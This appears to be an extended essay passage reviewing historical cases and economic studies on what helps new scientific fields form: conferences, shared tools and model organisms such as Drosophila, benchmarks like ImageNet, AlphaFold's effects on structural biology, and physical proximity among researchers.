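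In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course on phage methods at Cold Spring Harbor. It ran every year for about 25 years and was meant to turn outsiders into phage researchers. Many of the people who took it were already established in other subjects. Seymour Benzer, a physicist, took it in 1948 and later used one of the seven phages to map the inside of a gene. The group also held regular phage meetings, where members heard about results long before publication.

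Mullins's general account of how specialties grow fits this history fairly well. People who share an approach first keep in touch across institutions, and some then gather, with their students, in a few places. In the last step, as Quality Research International describes it, the students become successful in their own right, one institution can no longer hold them all, and the cluster disperses.

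Each arrangement seems to have served a different purpose. The shared viruses made results comparable, the course supplied recruits and the meetings spread news. But two people did the 1943 experiment before any of these existed. So the phage group needed only about two people to produce its first result, and the course and meetings are better evidence about what helped the field grow.

Even for the phage group, members' own accounts may overstate how much meetings and networks mattered. By one account, almost every line of teachers and students in American molecular biology leads back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey. Yet the discovery of DNA's structure depended on X-ray crystallography, which came from a separate tradition, although James Watson had been Luria's student. Creager (2009), in *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group*, points out that histories centred on instruments and materials give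 a different view of the field's turning points from histories of ideas and institutions. In 1952, for example, Hershey and Martha Chase used radioactive phosphorus and sulphur to show that a phage injects mainly DNA, and very little protein, into a bacterium. The experiment required radioactive materials, which had become much easier to get after the war, and summer courses could not have substituted for them.

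### Psychology and the supply of jobs

In a 1966 article, Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins argued that experimental psychology became a field in Germany because of the academic job market. In the nineteenth century, scientists in several countries had ideas about studying the mind by experiment, but only those in Germany trained a continuous line of students who regarded themselves as psychologists. Physiology was prestigious there, but relatively young men already held most of its professorships, so an ambitious physiologist might wait decades for one. Philosophy had more openings and less prestige. A physiologist who moved into philosophy could get a chair and keep his scientific standing by bringing laboratory methods with him.

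Wilhelm Wundt already held a chair at Leipzig when he set up his psychology laboratory there in 1879. The laboratory attracted students from Germany and abroad, and in the early 1880s he started a journal that published much of its work. Several of his American students went home and founded laboratories of their own.

This account rests on a comparison of only a few countries, and Ben-David and Collins knew which of them had succeeded before they looked for the reason. Wundt also opposed separating psychology from philosophy as late as 1913, which fits poorly with the claim that he founded a new profession, though he could have done so without meaning to. Still, the argument about jobs is a useful correction to the phage story, because the phage group could rely on existing posts in biology departments. A group without posts for its students would have had no members left after a generation,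 however good its meetings were.

### A conference that didn't happen

The American Political Science Association and the Midwest Political Science Association hold the largest conferences in political science. In 2012 the American association was due to meet in New Orleans on 30 August, but it cancelled with less than 48 hours' notice because of Hurricane Isaac. The cancellation is an unusually clean natural experiment because the association had already published the full programme, so we know who would have met.

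In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin traced 17,467 academics who appeared on the programmes of either conference between 2009 and 2012. They looked for later papers co-written by two participants in the same conference, excluding pairs who had presented a joint paper there. They then compared the change in these collaborations at the cancelled conference with the change at the Midwest one, which took place as usual in April.

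The cancellation lowered a participant's chance of later writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. A simpler calculation puts the loss at about 76 collaborations, or one for every 55 people on the programme. Collaborations fell between people at different institutions, with no clear effect on colleagues at the same institution, who could meet anyway.

The conference seems to have been most useful to people who already worked on similar topics. In the full sample, it roughly doubled the chance of collaborating with someone whose paper was in the same broad theme. When Campos and colleagues kept only people who had almost certainly planned to attend, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Being in the same session made no detectable difference, perhaps because people met their co-authors during breaks or because speakers in the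 same session mostly knew one another already.

The political scientists may have replaced many of the missing partners. Among people who attended only one of the two conferences in a year, the cancellation reduced publications by an estimated 0.03 papers per person over two years, with a margin of error of almost 0.08 either way. They published an estimated slightly fewer papers with people from the conference and slightly more with others, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are therefore consistent with either no loss of output or a modest one.

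Joint papers may have lost some quality. Those by people who had been due to attend the cancelled meeting appeared in journals ranked about five places lower, on average, than those by people whose conference had gone ahead. Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2016), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same cancellation and about 31,000 articles, and found that conferences increased the academic impact of the work presented at them.

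A field's only meeting might matter more than this, because political scientists had other conferences that year, a large literature and departments full of possible co-authors. A researcher in a field of fifty people might have no colleague within a thousand miles, although it would also be easier for her to write to the other forty-nine.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used a lottery to decide who would meet whom. Harvard Medical School was offering $50,000 grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The lottery assigned the 402 participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 90 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

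Afterwards, every participant got a booklet with the posters and contact details of everyone from all three evenings. People in different rooms therefore had the same written information about one another as people who had shared a room, so the experiment isolates the effect of meeting in person.

Of the pairs who had been in different rooms on the same evening, 0.16 per cent applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28 per cent of pairs in the same room, an increase of about 75 per cent. The numbers are small, however. Only 19 same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would have been expected to without any effect, so the meetings created roughly eight joint applicant pairs. The basic estimate was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Reviewers gave the same-room applications about the same scores as the others.

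The effect came mainly from people in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. Pairs who shared an area made up 11 of the 19 same-room pairs but only 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. This fits the hurricane result and is encouraging for young fields, since it suggests that even specialists in one medical school don't know all the colleagues they could usefully work with.

The longer-term results are less encouraging. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the same researchers' publications for six years and used electronic badges to record who had talked to whom. Pairs who talked wrote more papers together if they had some interests in common, but fewer if they came from the same field. Those from the same field also cited each other less, which Lane and colleagues attributed to competition. A specialised meeting may therefore help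 people to start projects together but also show them who their rivals are. This is a reason for a young field to invite some people from neighbouring subjects.

### When the journals stopped coming

The First World War disrupted scientific communication on a far larger scale. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) report in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 and only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from Germany and its former allies until 1926. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 and none in 1920 or 1924.

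Journals stopped arriving on time too. Iaria and colleagues checked the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each new issue:

| Journal | Delay before the war | Delay in 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* (German) | 26 days | about 500 days |
| *Comptes Rendus* (French) | 21 days | about 45 days |
| *Nature* (British) | 10 days | 27 days |

The share of citations going to recent work from the opposing side then fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Citations to the other side's pre-war work did not fall disproportionately, so scientists most likely cited the new research less because they hadn't seen it, rather than out of patriotism.

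Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by following 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared scientists in subjects that had relied on leading research from future enemy countries with those in subjects that had relied on leading research from home. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from future enemy countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about 33 per cent fewer papers a year, relative to the biologists.

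War work, such as the development of poison gas by chemists on both sides, doesn't seem to explain the result. It remained when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, and when they allowed each subject on each side to vary separately from year to year. The affected scientists had still not caught up by 1930, although journals were arriving almost normally by 1927. This is harder to explain, but perhaps they had lost students and projects that they couldn't easily replace.

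The war cut off journals, congresses, letters and visits more or less together, so the study can't directly separate their effects. But while congresses stopped for everyone, journals from friendly countries still arrived within weeks. Scientists who had relied on leading research from friendly countries suffered a decline about half as large, and it was neither statistically significant nor lasting. This suggests that losing access to written results mattered more than losing the congresses, though the estimates are too imprecise to settle it.

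American biochemistry is also the closest example of a young field in these experiments. Germany led the subject, which had yet to take off in the United States. Researchers in that position have few nearby colleagues to tell them what is new, so they depend heavily on news from elsewhere.

### Which function matters most?

The evidence is strongest for the benefit of early access to results. The wartime loss of about a third of output is much larger than anything that followed the cancelled conference, although years of isolation should do more damage than one missed meeting. Researchers can now post drafts online as soon as they finish them, so a new field can usually have this benefit without founding its own meetings or journals. Practical skill, such as how to use Feynman diagrams, is harder to share online.

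Experimental evidence shows that meetings help people find collaborators. But the meetings led to few additional collaborations, and the political scientists apparently found other partners when they missed one conference.

None of these studies measured the value of specialised refereeing. Researchers in a field without its own journal have to persuade editors and referees from older subjects, which could be a serious obstacle if those people think the work unimportant or don't understand it. The phage group still managed to publish the 1943 experiment in *Genetics* and the 1952 one in the *Journal of General Physiology*. Feynman diagrams also spread through ordinary physics journals. A new journal may do more for its authors' careers than for the quality of refereeing, since hiring committees want to see publications and the referees in a tiny field may share the field's mistakes.

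Careers probably matter most for whether a field lasts, although the evidence for this is historical and therefore weaker. A field that can't employ its students has nobody to replace its founders. Meetings don't create many jobs, though. The political science conference was also an important place for job interviews, yet in the year the hurricane cancelled it, the share of candidates who found academic posts was the same as in the years before and after.

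### Helpful or necessary?

None of these studies shows that a young field needs a venue of its own. The three experiments concern established disciplines or a single medical school, and they measure how much researchers gain from contact, not whether a field would have failed without it. The histories cover only fields that succeeded and had such venues, so survivorship bias is a problem here too.

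The histories suggest that a new field can at first rely heavily on the institutions of established ones. Delbrück and Luria met at a general scientific meeting, taught at a laboratory they didn't run and published in other fields' journals. Wundt took a chair in philosophy. This works only while the established fields are willing, and cryonics shows that they may not be. A field whose papers are rejected and whose students aren't hired by related fields has a much better case for its own journal and posts than one that merely finds their conferences too broad.

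## Do shared tools and model organisms start new fields?

The phage group's agreement to use the same seven viruses cost almost nothing and let a few scattered researchers compare their results. Krauss (2025) makes the much broader claim, in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, that new methods and tools start scientific fields in general. If so, a funder who wants a new field might do better to pay for a tool than for forty posts.

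### Is there a tool behind every field?

Krauss traced the origins of more than 350 major fields and concludes that a method or tool made each one possible. About a quarter of the fields are themselves a method or tool, such as X-ray crystallography, laser physics and econometrics. Statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible. Krauss argues that how fast new fields appear depends mainly on how fast new tools are made, and that large teams and extra funding are not common to all the fields.

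Krauss studied only fields that exist, so a funder can't use his list to estimate how often a new tool fails to start one. Suppose 200 tools started his 350 fields. Those could be half of 400 comparable tools invented over the same period, or 1% of 20,000, and his list would look the same.

Krauss also defines tools very broadly, to include telescopes, electrophoresis (which separates molecules with an electric field) and randomised controlled trials. It is hard to imagine an empirical field without a tool in this sense, and for the quarter of fields that are themselves tools, the finding is close to true by definition. Showing that a field needed a tool also doesn't explain when the field began. Krauss credits microscopy techniques with launching neuroscience, but people had been using microscopes for more than two centuries by then.

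One could test the claim about pace by checking whether fields appear faster when scientists make more tools. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) studied more than 3 million articles from 1980 to 2019 and found that the share mainly contributing a new method had doubled. The test would also need a count of new fields over the same years, including those that failed.

### How a shared organism saves work

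Shared tools could still lower the number of people a field needs, because they save researchers from repeating the same preparation. Suppose it takes one person five years to develop an organism and the methods for studying it, and one more year to get each result. Five people working separately would need 30 years of work to get one result each. If the first person shares the organism and methods, the same five results take 10 years of work. The saving matters most for people with little time. A student with two years could get two results using the shared organism and methods, but none working alone.

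Robert Kohler's history *Lords of the Fly* (1994) describes how this worked with the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Thomas Hunt Morgan bred the flies at Columbia University, where they were cheap to keep and produced a new generation in about two weeks. In 1910 he found a male with white eyes instead of the usual red, and more mutants soon turned up.

In 1913 Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant used such mutants to draw the first genetic map. Genes on the same chromosome usually pass to the offspring together, but paired chromosomes sometimes swap pieces, and a swap is more likely to separate two genes if they are far apart. If genes A and B separate in 5 per cent of offspring, B and C in 3 per cent, and A and C in 8 per cent, then B lies between A and C. Anyone who finds a new mutant can place its gene by crossing it with flies that carry mutations already on the map.

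So each mapped gene made the next one easier to map. Kohler compares the fly to a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. These are increasing returns to the number of mutants, not the number of researchers. Four researchers (Morgan, Sturtevant, Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller) did much of the early work.

Other laboratories could use the map only if their flies behaved the same way. Morgan's group bred standard stocks and gave them away, expecting recipients to share their own mutants and news in return. From 1934 a newsletter, the *Drosophila Information Service*, circulated lists of stocks and practical advice. A new laboratory could therefore start with reliable flies and a map that had taken others years to make.

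Genetics was already under way when biologists took up the fruit fly. They had rediscovered Mendel's work on peas in 1900 and were breeding other plants and animals to study inheritance. The fly let a few people make progress that would otherwise have required many more people.

### Benchmarks

In computer science, researchers can get some of the same savings from a benchmark, a shared test with fixed data and scoring. The best-known is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest, giving entrants about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories to train their programs on. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

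The winners of the ImageNet image-recognition contest had error rates of about 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto got 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up got 26.2. They used a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical connections, and trained it on two graphics cards made for computer games. Most computer-vision researchers had been using other methods, but within a couple of years nearly all the leading entrants had switched to neural networks.

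Three people could persuade a field so quickly because the benchmark supplied the data, the test and their rivals' scores. Building it had required tens of thousands of people, but they didn't need to be vision researchers. Li's team paid online workers to label the pictures. It is also unclear how much the benchmark contributed to the change, since neural networks had existed for decades and were already doing well in speech recognition, and graphics cards were getting faster anyway.

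Biologists trying to predict the shapes of proteins waited much longer for a comparable result. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes the contest these researchers have held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict structures that other scientists have worked out by experiment but not yet released. The judges treat a score of 90 as equal to an experiment. Up to 2016, the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold then scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. The benchmark made the breakthrough easy to recognise, but had not been enough to produce one in the first 24 years of the contest.

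### When research materials become easier to get

Historical accounts of a tool can't show what would have happened without it. Several economists have come closer to answering this by studying times when existing materials suddenly became cheaper or easier to obtain.

Furman and Stern (2006), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which store living cells and microbes, check their identity and supply them to any qualified scientist. Before these centres existed, researchers mostly got cells from one another. They might have to negotiate or offer co-authorship, and they could not be sure what they were getting. By one estimate, more than 20 per cent of cell lines may be misidentified.

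Resource centres tend to collect important materials, so the papers describing them would be highly cited anyway. To avoid this bias, Furman and Stern looked at three collections that moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest centre, for reasons unrelated to demand for the cells. Two came from institutes that were short of money, and the third moved when the scientist in charge changed jobs. Furman and Stern compared the 127 papers linked to these collections with similar papers from the same journals.

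Even before the move, the 127 papers linked to a collection were getting nearly twice as many citations as the comparison papers. After it, their citations rose by 50 to 125 per cent, depending on the estimation method. If a comparison paper got 4 citations a year, a linked paper would have got about 8 before the move and 12 to 18 afterwards. Someone who looked only at the later figures would credit the centre with the whole gap of 8 to 14 citations a year, although a gap of 4 existed before the move.

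The effect grew over time, and Furman and Stern found no sign that citations had started to climb before the move. The increase was smaller for materials with higher prices, as one would expect if access caused it. But the centre's catalogue names the original paper for each material, so it may simply have reminded some scientists what to cite. Citations also can't show whether more people were working on the subject.

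In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that eased intellectual-property restrictions on academics who used certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research that built on papers about these mice with research that built on papers about mice the agreements didn't cover. Research using the affected mice increased significantly, mainly because scientists explored a wider range of questions. Scientists did not create fewer new kinds of mice. Easier access also attracted new researchers, though they joined lines of work within an established science.

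A tool can also change which people a project needs. In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion sensor for its games console, and within days hackers had got it working with ordinary computers, which suddenly made motion sensing much cheaper for researchers. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, used the hack as a natural experiment and found that the cheaper technology partly replaced specialists in the area. It also helped specialists from other areas take part, usually by working with generalists whose broader knowledge could connect the two subjects.

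### What AlphaFold did to structural biology

AlphaFold is a harder test, because it could predict in minutes the kind of protein structures that structural biologists had spent their careers determining. Finding a single structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021, and more than 200 million were available a year later.

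In a study not yet peer reviewed, Hill and Stein found that structural biologists solved structures at almost exactly the same rate after AlphaFold's release as before. Near the end of the study period, more than 60 per cent of new structures came from data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. On average, they also didn't move much towards proteins that AlphaFold predicted badly.

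Scientists changed how they worked. In X-ray crystallography, the usual shortcut is to start from the structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the new data. Before 2021, scientists could do this only if somebody had already solved that structure, but afterwards they could start from a predicted one. Use of the shortcut had been about 40 percentage points lower for proteins without a solved relative than for those with one, and that gap shrank to less than 10 points.

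Scientists may have kept doing experiments because predictions miss details, such as how a protein changes shape when a drug binds to it. Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that experts prefer to continue the work they are trained for even when it has become less useful. Leading journals kept publishing the structures, which is some evidence against this, although the editors and referees may share the preference.

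Outside structural biology, there was a clear shift in which proteins people studied. Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structures were already known in 2021, for which the predictions added little, with proteins whose structures were not. Research on the second set rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the first, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean that more people were working on proteins, because researchers moving from known proteins to unknown ones would have produced the same result. There was no sign of a similar shift in early drug research, perhaps because a structure is of little use to drug developers until somebody knows what the protein does.

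Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) are more enthusiastic. In *AI in Science*, they found that researchers building on AlphaFold2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. Innovation Growth Lab, which produced the study, had support from Google DeepMind but says it kept full control of the analysis.

AlphaFold users submitted 47 per cent more structures although the total hardly changed, perhaps because users were a small minority. If they had accounted for a tenth of all structures, this increase would have raised the total by less than 5 per cent, which would be easy to miss. Another possible explanation is that laboratories which were about to become more productive adopted AlphaFold first. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that they can't rule this out, so Hill and Stein's results are a better guide to the effect on the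 whole field.

*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimates that AlphaFold's effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists declined between 2022 and 2024. The paper's explanation is that simpler versions and better tutorials had let biologists use the program without computer scientists' help. This fits the timing, but the study doesn't test it against other explanations, such as fading novelty.

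AlphaFold and cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins with an electron beam, changed structural biology but did not create a new field. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) compares their effects by tracking new ideas in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. Cryo-electron microscopy changed experimental practice throughout the subject. AlphaFold probably produced new concepts only in a fairly small computational community, and otherwise revived old questions about proteins whose structures nobody had been able to solve.

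### Crowding onto what the tool makes easy

A shared tool also influences which questions people ask. Kohler recounts that Morgan had begun breeding flies to study evolution, but they produced so many mutants that he turned to mapping genes. The change was probably worthwhile, though it would have been less so if everyone interested in evolution had done the same.

Research on human genes shows how long the influence of tools and model organisms can last. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that the number of papers about a gene could be predicted largely from its basic chemical, physical and biological properties. Including the amount of research on related genes in model organisms improved the predictions. Many of the properties affect how easy a gene was to study with the methods of past decades.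 Scientists now have better methods, but they still tend to work on the genes that their predecessors found convenient. Career prospects also encourage this, since young researchers who worked on little-known genes were about half as likely to end up running their own laboratories.

Hill and Stein's data show the same concentration. Among the proteins they studied, those with a known structure had, on average, 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the rest. Some of that gap is deserved, because scientists try to solve the structures of the most important proteins first. But even a 40 per cent rise in papers on the other proteins, relative to proteins with a known structure, would still leave a gap of about 6 to 13 times.

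Unlike most tools, AlphaFold drew attention to neglected proteins, probably because its predictions were about as reliable for unsolved proteins as for solved ones. The older crystallography shortcut worked only for proteins similar to those already solved, which gave researchers a reason to keep studying similar proteins. A funder worried about crowding should therefore ask whether a tool works equally well across the subject or only on the part its makers cared about.

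Relying on one shared tool also exposes everyone in a small field to any fault in it. The KB cell line supposedly came from an oral cancer, but cervical cancer cells had contaminated and replaced the original cells. Furman and Stern note that, although this was well documented, scientists published more than 300 articles based on the KB line between 1998 and 2000, many of them claiming findings about oral cancer. In a large field, other groups using different cells would probably notice the discrepancy, but a field of ten people may not have any other groups.

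### Do tools replace people or attract them?

Shared tools can increase or reduce the number of people a field needs, depending on how much more research people want to do once each result takes less work. Suppose a tool halves the work needed for each result. If researchers then pursue three times as many results, the field needs 50 per cent more people. If they pursue only one and a half times as many, it needs 25 per cent fewer. The engineered mice look like the first case, since cheaper access brought in newcomers with new questions. Structural biologists carried on much as before after AlphaFold, so a large fall in cost didn't noticeably shrink the field AlphaFold was expected to replace.

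For a young field, the more useful effect of a shared tool is that it lets a few people do more. None of these studies measured a minimum field size before and after a tool arrived, but the fly stocks and ImageNet both allowed very small teams to produce results that others could check and build on. These teams relied on work that others had already put into the tools. AlphaFold's developers trained it on protein structures that experimenters had been depositing in a public database since the 1970s. There are now about 130,000 distinct structures, which at $100,000 each would have cost about $13 billion. A small field can't pay for anything like that, so it does best when it can use what a larger field has already built.

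A shared tool also needs someone to maintain it. Furman and Stern mention three university culture collections that needed a new home in January 2002, and two of them were defunct by July. In a field of ten researchers, one full-time maintainer is a tenth of the workforce, and journals and hiring committees may give that person little credit. If a volunteer does the job, the field could lose its shared tool when that person retires.

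## Do researchers do better work when they are in the same place?

Researchers can send one another fly stocks, data and programs, so they can share tools without working in the same building, but they might still get more done if they worked together in person. Economists have tested this with natural experiments, including an asbestos clean-up in Paris and the Nazi dismissal of German professors. Their results seem to conflict, partly because proximity can help researchers in several ways and few studies capture more than one or two of them.

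### How proximity could help

Researchers who work near each other meet by chance and discover that they could work together. The economist Robert Solow expected to make a career in statistics and econometrics until he got an office near Paul Samuelson's. He later said that their regular conversations drew him towards mainstream economics, and both men won Nobel prizes.

People also pick up tacit skills from those around them, which are skills that are hard to write down, such as telling when a cell culture looks unhealthy. Students probably gain the most from this, because they have the most to learn. Being nearby also makes work easier for existing collaborators, since they can settle in five minutes at a whiteboard what might take a week of messages.

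The other two benefits don't require researchers to talk to one another. Ten laboratories can share a microscope that none of them could afford alone. In a city with many employers, a researcher can find a job that suits her skills, or replace one she has lost, without moving her family.

Some of these benefits last longer than others. If two long-standing collaborators move to different cities, working together becomes harder, but they still know each other and keep the skills they learned. A study of researchers who separate could therefore find little effect, even if they only started working together because they were in the same place.

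### Inventors in large clusters

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) defines a cluster as the inventors in one field and one city. The ten largest clusters contain 69 per cent of American inventors in computer science and 77 per cent in semiconductors. Moretti used patents from 1971 to 2007 to follow 109,846 inventors, and found that the same inventor produced more patents when her cluster was larger. The elasticity was 0.0676, so an inventor in a cluster twice as large would produce about 5 per cent more patents, and in one ten times as large about 17 per cent more.

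He also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline after 1996 roughly halved the high-tech cluster. Local inventors outside Kodak and photography became about 20 per cent less productive, relative to inventors in other cities. With an elasticity of 0.0676, halving a cluster should reduce its inventors' productivity by less than 5 per cent. Most of the drop in Rochester may therefore have come from other effects of losing the city's main employer, such as the loss of suppliers and investors.

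The general estimate could also be misleading, because promising inventors may move to big clusters just as their careers take off, and a local subsidy could increase both the number of inventors and their patents. Moretti ran two checks for these problems, but Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, found that neither works.

Moretti ran an event study, which tracks inventors' patents in the years before and after they move. If moving to a larger cluster makes people more productive, those who move to much larger clusters should gain more than those who move to slightly larger ones. But his model left out the change in cluster size that came from moving. When Wiebe added it, he found no effect.

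In the other check, Moretti tried to isolate changes in cluster size unrelated to local conditions, using the number of inventors whom firms employed in other cities. He meant to calculate each city's yearly change in this number, but he hadn't sorted the data by city, so his program sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's. After Wiebe corrected the error, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

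Larger clusters may still make inventors more productive, despite these corrections. The data include an inventor's location only in years when she patents, so some moves are misdated or missing, and Wiebe accepts that this could hide a real effect. But Moretti's figures now show only that inventors patent more when their clusters are larger, not that the clusters are the cause. The American Economic Review, which had published the original paper, printed Wiebe's comment in its July 2026 issue, which contains no reply from Moretti.

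Wiebe lists eight smaller problems in his post *Moretti replication published in AER*, and correcting one of them reverses a result. Moretti had reported that inventors in larger clusters also produced better patents, measured by the logarithm of citations. Zero has no logarithm, so he added 0.00001 to every citation count. As a result, going from zero citations to one raises the measure about five times as much as going from one to ten. When Wiebe added 1 instead, patent quality fell as clusters grew. Wiebe suggests that big firms in big cities may file many patents mainly for use in lawsuits.

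The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's paper because its funding of housing policy relied on the paper as the main evidence about technology clusters. Wiebe advises against changing one's mind much about agglomeration based on this one paper.

Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, use state taxes to predict where top inventors will move, and report that these arrivals affect how much local inventors patent. This addresses one of the main problems in Moretti's study, because an inventor who moves for tax reasons isn't moving because the local inventors are already doing well. But taxes may also affect local firms directly, and the method depends on separating that effect from the effect of the arrivals.

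### Laboratories that had to move

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) uses 39,527 publications to examine who worked with whom after laboratories were moved around the Jussieu campus in Paris, home to one of France's leading science universities. The government had banned asbestos from public buildings, and a separate agency spent 17 years removing it from the campus, moving the laboratories in five waves starting in 1997. Researchers often had little notice and little say in where they went, so many ended up next to people they hadn't chosen.

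The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs. Becoming neighbours raised a pair's chance of publishing together in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini describes as a 3.5-fold increase. Only 0.4 per cent of all pairs published together in an average year. The effect is small in absolute terms. If all 383 pairs had been neighbours at once, about six more would have published together each year. The increase took at least two years to appear.

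Catalini found no significant fall in joint work when neighbouring laboratories were separated. He infers that proximity mainly helps scientists find partners, and that they can continue to work together once they are apart. The evidence that collaboration survives separation is weak. In one of his models, separated laboratories wrote an estimated 36 per cent fewer papers together, but the margin of error is wide, and the true change could be anything from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of about a fifth.

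He also grouped the pairs by how similar their work was before the moves, based on the keywords on their papers. The table shows the change in a pair's yearly chance of publishing together, in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins of error calculated from his results.

| Pair's earlier keywords | After becoming neighbours | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| More similar than the median | +0.6 ± 2.5 | −2.0 ± 2.2 |
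| Less similar than the median | +1.8 ± 1.8 | +2.4 ± 3.6 |

Catalini takes this to mean that laboratories with similar interests already knew of each other through conferences and journals, so only the dissimilar ones needed an introduction. That is plausible, but the margins of error overlap too much to confirm it. The result also differs from those of the Harvard lottery and the cancelled political science conference, where meeting mostly helped people with similar interests. This may be because people on one campus have had years to find the colleagues most like themselves, unlike people at a conference.

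Catalini estimates that neighbouring laboratories that worked together were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the top quarter for citations. They also seem to have produced more papers in the bottom quarter. He suggests that when joint work is easy, people put more effort into strong ideas and also try weak ones that they would otherwise have dropped.

New neighbours partly replaced other collaborators. During the moves, the share of campus affiliations on a laboratory's papers that came from other laboratories in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the share from elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points, so laboratories did relatively less joint work with other laboratories overall. They published no less during the moves, although one scientist thought he had lost a year over a decade to the disruption. Laboratories in the same building also gradually came to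 cite more of the same literature, even in papers they wrote separately, and this overlap shrank after they moved apart.

### Losing good colleagues

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Göttingen lost several of the world's best mathematicians, including Emmy Noether and Richard Courant, while some departments lost nobody. Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used the dismissals to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. If they had depended on their local colleagues, those in the worst-hit departments should have published less than those elsewhere.

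He found no evidence that they did, and the version published in 2012 reported the same result. Even the loss of very eminent scientists made no measurable difference to the colleagues they left behind. The dismissals also freed up posts and equipment, which might have made up for some of the damage. A professor in a small department may also have had no nearby colleague in his own specialty to lose.

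Students suffered much more. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger used the same dismissals to study doctoral students in mathematics. A rise of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors made its students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. *Peer Effects in Science* attributes the difference to young researchers' lack of a professional network outside their university. Professors had such networks, and the quality of their co-authors strongly affected their output. Students may also have lost the people who would have recommended them for jobs, so worse teaching may not explain the whole effect on their careers.

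*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) found a similar result for established researchers. It studied the co-authors of 112 eminent academics who died suddenly and prematurely. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent after the death and did not recover. Output fell no more for co-authors in the same place as the academic who died than for those far away, which Azoulay called "the big surprise" in a release from UC San Diego.

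How close a co-author's research was to the star's mattered more. A former student who still worked on the star's topics might see twice the decline of a collaborator with other interests. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the star's influence reached as far as the subject's "invisible college", wherever its members lived. (Outsiders tend to enter a subfield after its star dies, so the co-authors' loss isn't necessarily the field's.)

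Everyone in this sample had already written a paper with the star, so comparing near and distant co-authors can't show whether proximity led them to collaborate. The comparison also leaves out nearby colleagues who had learned from the star without co-authoring a paper.

### Did the internet make distance matter less?

Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?*, followed economics and finance scholars who had worked at a top-25 university at some point over three decades. They observed the same people at different universities, so they could separate the university's effect on productivity from the person's ability. In the 1970s, scholars were more productive while at an elite university. This advantage weakened in the 1980s and disappeared by the 1990s. Elite departments still had very productive people, but those people would apparently have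 published about as much elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues attribute the change to researchers no longer needing to be physically near productive colleagues. Better communication is the obvious reason, but the internet can explain only part of the decline, because it was under way in the 1980s, before the web existed and when many academics did not yet use email. Cheaper flights and phone calls probably helped. Economists need little more than a computer, so biologists who rely on a university's microscopes might not have gained the same freedom.

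In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications and found that teams spread over several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one city. This was true for every field, period and team size they examined. Members of remote teams were also less likely to collaborate on conceiving ideas and designing the research, and more likely to collaborate on later technical tasks, such as analysing data.

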